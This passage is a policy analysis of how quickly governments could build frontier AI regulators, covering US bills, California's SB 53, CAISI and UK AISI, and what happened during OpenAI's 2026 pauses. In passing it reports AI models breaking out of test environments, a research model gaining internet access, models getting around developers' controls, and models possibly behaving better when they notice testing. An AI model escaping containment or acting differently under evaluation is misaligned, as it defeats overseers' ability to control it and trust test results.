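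California's speed caused a similar problem. LawAI points out that three of SB 53's four kinds of reportable incident require physical harm to have happened already, so a developer might not have to report that a foreign state had stolen its model. The state's emergency office receives the reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to order a technical investigation. California's governor has since ordered officials to recommend a new definition of a reportable incident. If legislators adopt one in 2027, the state will have taken at least 15 months after signing the law to get a definition that fits the incidents of 2026. That would still be much faster than CIRCIA, which suggests that passing a simple law and correcting it can work better than waiting for a perfect rule.

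### The federal bills

Congress has passed no law on licensing or inspecting frontier AI. The main proposals stood as follows in early December 2026.

| Bill | Status | Timing and resources |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June | $100 million a year for CAISI, 2027 to 2029 |
| FRONTIER Act, first version | In two House committees since July | Three sets of rules within 180 days |
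| FRONTIER Act, revised | New text from Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff | Approval needed before each release |
| SAFE AI Act | Bipartisan discussion draft | Emergency halts almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released the 269-page Great American AI Act to collect comments before formally introducing it (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). In July they introduced part of it separately as the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). LegiScan lists no action on that bill since its referral to two committees (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version.

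Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without a consensus and a president opposed to regulation. Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill would have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. But Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) observe in *The strongest AI bills yet* that there are now three serious bills that would give the government power to block dangerous models, which would have been hard to imagine a few months earlier.

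The first FRONTIER Act sets a deadline for writing rules but doesn't fund the staff to write them. It gives a new under secretary in the Commerce Department 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, rules for licensing private verifiers, and criteria for deciding when a changed model counts as new, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the under secretary's position is created by one line in the definitions. The bill provides no budget and no special hiring powers, although the earlier draft had both. If the agency took six months to appoint a leader and hire its first staff, the 180 days would run out before it wrote anything.

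The SAFE AI Act's 18-month timeline is ambitious compared with what other regulators have managed, though Hashim and colleagues call it "a very, very long wait" given the pace of AI.

### Several years of work in one sentence

OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal framework has a similar problem. In the commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan concludes that the blueprint's list of duties is really a sequence of steps, and that the blueprint compresses a "multi-year build into single sentences".

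For example, the blueprint would have large developers hire an independent auditor every year. Someone would first have to write common audit standards. CAISI would then have to decide which firms qualify, and those firms would have to find people who understand frontier models. If standards take 24 months, accreditation 12 and the first audits 6, this one requirement would take three and a half years to put into effect.

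According to Khan, governments could set up some parts of AI regulation quickly but not others. Congress could copy transparency duties from existing state laws and company reports, and whistleblower protections from financial law. Evaluations, thresholds and audits would take longer because they depend on measuring loss of control over an AI system and progress towards AI that improves itself, and there is no agreed way to measure either yet. CAISI would also have to develop several of these measurement methods at once with the same few experts, which is a common reason new agencies fall short.

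The blueprint is more careful than this criticism suggests, since it says that CAISI should take on new duties gradually and that evaluations should become compulsory only once the centre has the skill and capacity to do them. OpenAI also wants Congress to override state laws that cover the same risks "with this comprehensive federal framework in place", but the blueprint does not make clear whether that means when Congress passes the law or when the federal system is working.

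Khan warns that if Congress overrides state laws on the day the federal law passes, developers could spend years under neither state nor federal regulation. SB 53 is already in force, so this would remove existing duties before their federal replacements were ready. The Great American AI Act draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If the federal system took four years to build, the states would get their powers back a year before it was ready. Federal transparency duties could start early, which would narrow the gap. Congress could close it by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement was working. None of the three newest bills overrides stronger state laws, so at least some legislators seem to have accepted the point.

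### The critical path

The cases above give extremes for each step. This estimate of a typical path uses middle values, chosen by judgement: 12 months for the statute, 6 for leaders and first staff, 18 for rules, 24 for standards, 12 to train inspectors, 12 to accredit auditors, and 6 for the first inspections. Eighteen months for rules is optimistic compared with GAO's average of four years, but Ofcom finished its first online safety codes 14 months after Parliament passed the law, and it had far more companies to cover than an AI regulator would.

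The steps fit together in this order:

1. Legislators pass the statute.
2. The agency appoints leaders and hires its first staff.
3. Staff write rules, develop standards and train inspectors at the same time. This stage lasts as long as the slowest of these jobs.
4. The agency accredits private auditors, who need the finished rules and standards.
5. Inspectors and auditors complete the first inspections.

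With no statute, the middle path takes 12 + 6 + 24 + 12 + 6 = 60 months. The agency can skip accreditation if officials assess the models themselves, which Khan suggests Congress consider while there are so few developers. The last row of the table assumes an institute that already has leaders, trained evaluators and half-finished standards, and that does its own assessments. Its path takes 24 months, with 18 for the rules and 6 for the first inspections.

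| Starting point | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| No statute | 22 months | 60 months | 143 months |
| Statute but no staff | 20 months | 48 months | 104 months |
| Statute but no staff, officials do the assessments | 15 months | 36 months | 84 months |
| Working institute with new powers | 9 months | 24 months | 72 months |

Few governments would be fast at every step or slow at every step, so the true range is narrower than the table's. Much of the time in the slow column comes from CIRCIA. If the rules took GAO's average of four years and every other step went at the middle pace, setting up the working institute would take 54 months. A court could add 4 to 16 months to any row by suspending the rules.

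Speeding up one step often saves no time overall, because another step takes longer. A new agency on the middle path could cut the time it spends on rules from 18 months to 9 and still finish on the same date, as it would be waiting for the standards. Halving only the time for standards would save just 6 months, since the rules would then be the slowest step. A working institute already has well-advanced standards, so spending less time on rules would let it finish sooner.

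The table gives the date of the first inspections, but an agency could need much longer to cover every developer. At the growth rates estimated earlier, CAISI would take 2.7 to 5.8 years to reach 120 staff, the low end of what a full programme needs. UK AISI already has about that many and would fit the last row better, although Britain would first have to pass a law giving it powers.

### Pauses of three months, one year and three years

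The next table shows how far each government would have got when the pause ended, on the middle path with officials doing the assessments.

| Starting point | After 3 months | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No statute | A bill under debate | A statute, but no agency | Rules finished, standards three-quarters done |
| Statute but no staff | Some leaders appointed | A third of the way through the rules | First inspections just finished |
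| Working institute with new powers | Rules barely begun | Two-thirds of the way through the rules | In operation for a year |

A three-month pause would be too short to set up any of them, even on the fast path. Simple duties could take effect in that time if legislators acted on the first day, since California's came into force three months after the governor signed them. A year would be enough only for a working institute on the fast path, which takes nine months. Three years would be enough for an institute with new powers, and just enough for a new agency that started with a statute.

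Which row applies depends partly on how the pause begins. If Congress ordered it by law, the same law could create the regulator, and the government would start with a statute but no staff. If companies paused voluntarily, Congress would still have to pass a statute, and a three-year pause would probably end about a year before the first inspections.

### Emergency powers

Emergency powers can let a government stop a model sooner. American agencies may skip advance public comment when they have good cause, which is how the Interior Department issued its drilling safety rule six months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion. But courts read this exception narrowly, and an agency that skips comments may later have to defend its rule on a weaker record.

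The first FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce secretary restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only with fresh findings. Holding one developer back for a year would take a provisional order and four final ones, so holding back five would take 25 orders, each open to a hearing and then to court review. This power would be a poor way to impose a general pause, though it suits restricting a dangerous model.

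The executive can also set deadlines without waiting for Congress. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Companies may well sign contracts by then, but setting a deadline doesn't produce experienced auditors or standards for them to apply, so the first reports may mostly reflect each auditor's own methods.

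### What governments could prepare beforehand

Preparation would shorten the setup time more reliably. CAISI and UK AISI can develop and publish test standards without new powers, and officials can draft rules before a bill passes. If a new agency inherited finished standards and a draft rule that needed only nine more months of comment and revision, training inspectors would be the slowest job in the third stage. The agency would then need 6 + 12 + 6 = 24 months instead of 36. If other agencies also lent it trained inspectors, the total would fall to 21 months.

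Some of the useful preparation is routine. Personnel offices could write and grade the job descriptions for AI inspectors, and agencies could agree on how to share classified data on biological and cyber threats. Khan notes that usable arrangements for such sharing don't yet exist and may be harder to set up than the intelligence was to gather. Legislators could also define a reportable incident in the statute by listing events that officials can observe. LawAI proposes examples for California, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own, whether or not anyone was harmed. Such a list would leave the agency less to argue about than words like "serious" or "substantial", and officials could add to it by regulation as new kinds of incident appeared.

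## Is the shortage one of time or of political mandate?

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. Each has had three years to hire evaluators, write tests and draft standards, and the British institute has got much further than the American one. A pause would address regulators' biggest problem if they mainly lack time. It might change little if they instead lack a mandate, meaning the legal authority and political backing to act, including a budget and the freedom to report what they find.

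If time is scarce, even an institute with plenty of money and support should fall behind the frontier. If mandate is scarce, institutes of the same age should differ according to their backing, and those without backing should change little over the years. Both could be scarce. A government that lacks the will to regulate now might later change its mind and find that hiring staff and setting standards still take years.

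### Two institutes of the same age

In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put UK AISI's funding at almost six times that of CAISI, the American centre, and its staff at more than three times as large. The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported flaws privately, so these lists are an imperfect measure of its work.

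A lack of skill doesn't seem to explain the difference. Transformer reports that CAISSI is widely thought to have some of the best technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. When the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June, the centre, then called CAISI, finished assessing it in 22 days. It found that the model's cyber capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier (CAISI, 2026). UK AISI, which has a much larger team, reached a similar estimate of the gap, four to seven months.

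Other differences between the countries could matter. Britain's taskforce started seven months before the institutes, and Britain pays its evaluators more than ordinary civil servants. The American centre tests companies with a lot of influence in Washington. But a change of government can't be the whole explanation. Britain elected a new government in 2024 and dropped the word "safety" from its institute's name in 2025, but the institute kept its funding and went on publishing.

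### What happened to the American centre

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The centre continued to test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, but also took on the job of opposing foreign rules that might burden American companies.

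The centre's position got worse in the spring of 2026. In April the White House forced out its new director, Collin Burns, within days. In May, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed details of the centre's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website without explanation. Late that month the White House invited AI executives to the signing of an executive order on advanced AI, then abruptly postponed it (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

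President Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June, asking officials to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before releasing them to other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the May draft had allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had wanted 14. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models the scheme covered, using classified tests of the models' cyber capabilities.

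*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the administration's order in the Federal Register, credits America's lead in AI to its talented industry and to the government's refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It also says that advanced AI raises new national security concerns. It specifies that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence to develop or release a model. The order never mentions CAISI and gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through the head of NIST.

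Putting the NSA in charge makes sense if cyberattacks are the main worry. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director would both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It recommends having the assessments checked by federally funded research centres, which don't depend on the developers for money.

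A week after the order, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. The instruction came as officials worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. A detailed report on a model's weaknesses can help an attacker, but UK AISI faces the same problem and still publishes findings on closed models.

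Some Republicans also objected. On 30 June, Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish as much of its research as possible. His letter praised the centre's reports on security flaws in Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

It is unclear whether anyone formally lifted the instruction. The centre published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, and NIST lists later work on another Chinese model and on how to prepare for incidents during training and testing. But ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had begun in August to ask why. These accounts would be consistent if officials allowed reports on Chinese models and on methods but still held back reports on American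 models.

Dean Ball, who helped write the administration's AI Action Plan, wrote in June that the centre's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the time since the Mythos crisis began. He added in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that they could not even communicate with other agencies. But two people familiar with the centre told Transformer in July that it was still testing models and doing research. Ball's account was second-hand, and the order may have been brief or covered only some of the work.

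### Power without the experts

The US government restricted models that June, but the centre's experts had little say in the decision. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department cut off access on 12 June, but its results appear to have had little effect. The decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Nobody in the government or the companies had a legal duty to listen to the centre.

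Ball wrote that the administration didn't seem to know what a company had to do to get a powerful model approved. A larger technical staff would have helped officials write a standard. But if they had doubled the number of evaluators that month and still ignored their findings, the decision would have been the same. This fits the view that political mandate is scarce. Ball also thought that a standard published then might be irrelevant by September, which gives some support to the view that time is scarce.

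The centre's director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. MeriTalk reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. The centre still had no permanent leader in November.

### The September accord

On 29 September, after several companies had disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists what companies that train and deploy frontier models should have:

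1. Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. A committee of independent board members that receives the auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though it says that governments may eventually want to put its measures into law. The auditors' findings would go to the company's board. If a company ignored the findings, the accord would give officials no power to act.

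On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. On 4 October the press reported a new Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members also include the vice president and the Treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

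The Force is responsible for implementing the accord. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the Force may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards. On 9 October, the Force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. A month later, ABC News reported that the administration had not explained how it would monitor whether companies kept to the accord.

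### Closer to the White House

In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The official reason, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information, was that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes AI decisions. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

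Critics fear that the White House will change or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that closer contact will bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The official reason is plausible, because in June the centre was too far from the decision to influence it. But Cairncross also helped stop its public reports. The centre might gain influence over decisions but lose the ability to disagree with them in public. No law now protects its right to publish, and one that did would reduce that risk.

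### What Britain's backing does not cover

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in unreleased models and bringing strong technical staff into government. AISI's work also reaches decision-makers. Transformer notes that AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and that the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre.

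UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and would need a new law to get it. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI new models until American agencies had reviewed them. The request covered models the companies had announced on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A senior US official gave the reason that "they're American companies" and said the policy applied to every new frontier model.

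The White House dropped the request after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) described this as a softer American stance on international safety work. Still, a foreign government's request had cut off access that three years of funding had helped Britain build, and more time would not have prevented that.

A British law would only partly solve the problem. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but this would give officials little power over a model that a Californian company used only for its own research. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute should also do more work that doesn't depend on early access, such as helping to set requirements for private British evaluators and developing Inspect, its free testing software, which other countries' institutes already use. They concede that supporting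 a private industry would take the institute beyond its current remit and require a political decision.

The British institute also shows that time is scarce. It has had steady support for three years, yet it adds only about 28 technical staff a year. Strong political backing let the Transportation Security Administration grow far faster, but its recruits did routine work. The institute and Anthropic still disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they notice when they are being tested. More legal power wouldn't settle that question, although better access might help.

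The shortage is one of political mandate for some parts of regulatory capacity and of time for others. Money, access to models and the freedom to publish depend mostly on mandate, and a government can grant them within months. Training evaluators and developing reliable tests takes years, even with good support. The United States is short of both time and mandate, but it can't make much use of extra time without the mandate.

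### What governments did during OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its frontier work twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access.

| Period | OpenAI | Governments |
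|---|---|---|
| 18 August to about 1 September | Pauses some reinforcement learning | The White House finalises its voluntary testing scheme in August but doesn't publish it |
| 20 September to 1 October | Pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | The White House asks companies to withhold models from UK AISI, then signs the accord |
| 4 to 13 October | Has resumed work | The US forms its task force, demands incident reports and lets British testing resume. Britain publishes guidance and renews a partnership with Canada |

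Most of this can't be credited to the pauses. The June order had given officials 60 days to design the testing scheme, so the scheme was due on 1 August anyway. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House still hadn't published it. The accord followed a series of alarming incidents, which also prompted OpenAI's pauses.

The same is probably true of the British guidance. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, describes it as addressing gaps that appear while companies train and test frontier models. Britain's agreement with Canada covers information sharing, coordinated evaluations and possible staff exchanges (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). The two governments reached this agreement without a general pause.

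The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, which is too short to tell whether a pause helps a government hire. An agency of 33 people that grows by 25% a year would add about half a person in that time. The pauses also didn't reduce the number of models to test, because other companies kept working and OpenAI itself released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days into the September pause.

Even a few weeks is long enough for governments to take steps that need only a decision. The White House could have published its testing scheme, appointed a director for CAISSI or allowed it to report on American models. There is no sign that the White House did any of these during either pause, and British access to new models got worse during the September one. This is weak evidence that governments lack political mandate more than time. One company's short, voluntary pause put little pressure on officials,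 and a long pause across the industry might have a different effect.

### Building capacity without a pause

In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argue that governments should build regulatory capacity now but restrict AI development only once the need is clear. They assume that transformative AI may arrive within about ten years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, and that nobody yet knows how best to govern it. They argue that governments may lock in bad rules if they regulate too early, but won't have time to build competent institutions if they wait until the risks are obvious.

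Winter and Bullock therefore recommend steps that would be useful in many possible futures:

- Companies report information about frontier models to the government.
- Employees can safely tell officials about dangers.
- Allied governments share what they know about models' capabilities and risks.
- Agencies can update legal definitions without waiting for a new statute.
- Governments build the capacity to test models before release, in both voluntary and mandatory schemes.
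- Officials publish voluntary standards for protecting model weights from theft.

They expect these steps to cost taxpayers money but burden companies very little. That seems right for whistleblower protection and information sharing. It is less clear for mandatory testing, which could delay a release if the agency were short of staff.

The main reply is that the need for capacity keeps growing while governments build it. The table shows how a pause and a mandate might interact. Under its assumptions, a government starts with a quarter of the capacity it needs, and the need doubles each year unless a pause freezes it. Capacity grows by 45% a year with a strong new mandate and stays flat without one, as CAISI's appropriation has since 2024.

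| Case | Share of needed capacity after two years | Share if need then jumps to where it would have been |
|---|---|---|
| No pause, no new mandate | 6% | Not applicable |
| No pause, strong mandate | 13% | Not applicable |
| Two-year pause, no new mandate | 25% | 6% |
| Two-year pause, strong mandate | 53% | 13% |

On these numbers, a pause alone improves the ratio more than a mandate alone, but only while the pause lasts. If all the postponed growth in need arrives when the pause ends, the government is better off only by the capacity it built during the pause. A gradual restart would preserve more of the benefit, because the agency could keep growing between steps.

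The table is somewhat unfair to Winter and Bullock because it treats capacity as growing only with staff. A legal right to examine unreleased models could immediately make an agency of 100 people much more capable. But after that one-off gain, capacity would still have to double every year to keep up with a need that doubles every year. Their plan seems best suited to a world where AI advances more slowly than it has recently, or where a government wants to be able to enforce a pause it may later need to impose.

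Their plan also depends on governments acting before a crisis, which the American government has mostly failed to do. Bullock told Transformer that maybe nothing would happen until people got hurt or "some scary thing happens", and that there might then be a lot of interest in strengthening the centre.

### Could a pause create the mandate?

Supporters of a pause can argue that a pause law would provide much of the mandate that CAISSI lacks, as well as time. The legislature would have to say who enforces the law, let officials into data centres and pay for inspectors. Companies that couldn't resume development until a regulator was ready would also have a reason to lobby for its budget, as utilities with idle reactors probably did after the 1971 court ruling.

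This is a good argument for a pause that legislators impose and fund in the same law. It doesn't support voluntary pauses like OpenAI's, or a halt that a president imposes by order and can lift the next month. Legislators can also create duties without paying for them, as in the first version of the FRONTIER Act. Even after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, Congress withheld most of the extra money the drilling agency asked for.

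The mandate in a pause law might also be too narrow. Enforcing a pause would require the power to find large training runs, but not necessarily the power to judge whether a new model is safe. An agency with only the first power would reach the end of the pause with skilled chip inspectors but few evaluators. Legislators could avoid this by writing the licensing rules into the pause law and funding the agency for several years in advance, so that its budget didn't depend on whether people were still worried.

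A legislature willing to stop a very large industry would probably also be willing to license it. If so, the change in political opinion that led to the pause would also create the mandate to regulate. The pause would still help, because frontier AI wouldn't advance while the new agency hired staff. But campaigners couldn't count on a pause to produce political will that didn't already exist.

### After the November elections

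Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Candidates of both parties campaigned on AI, mostly on jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Those concerns may not lead to support for a technical agency that tests frontier models.

Without the president, the new majority's committees can demand the centre's unpublished reports, question the officials who stopped them, and ask how the White House is monitoring the accord. Money may also be easier to get. Transformer reports that a House rule stopped members from authorising more than $20 million for the centre in this year's bill, because the Appropriations Committee had set that ceiling. The new majority will control that committee. Trump would have to sign the final spending bill, but he is less likely to veto funding for several departments because of one small centre.

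Legal independence will be harder to achieve. Lawmakers could revive part of the Great American AI Act that would move the centre out of NIST and have it license private auditors. Some have discussed moving the centre to the Energy, War or State Department, because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting growth could conflict with safety. Any such law would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses, which would require many Republican votes. Budd's letter suggests that some Republicans would support the right to publish, but it doesn't mention a power to block models.

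Trump's position may also be changing. He has repeatedly dismissed binding safety rules, but his task force now tells developers they must report security incidents. Another serious incident could push him further toward binding rules. A larger budget and more scrutiny from Congress seem likely. A strong licensing law before the next president takes office in January 2029 seems possible but less likely than not.

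The budget calendar limits how soon the election can affect the centre's funding. If the current Congress extends the stopgap law into 2027, the new majority could raise that funding within months. If the current Congress passes a full budget instead, the next regular opportunity is the fiscal year that starts in October 2027. Hiring and training an evaluator takes nine to fifteen months, so people hired with that year's money would start working independently between July 2028 and January 2029.
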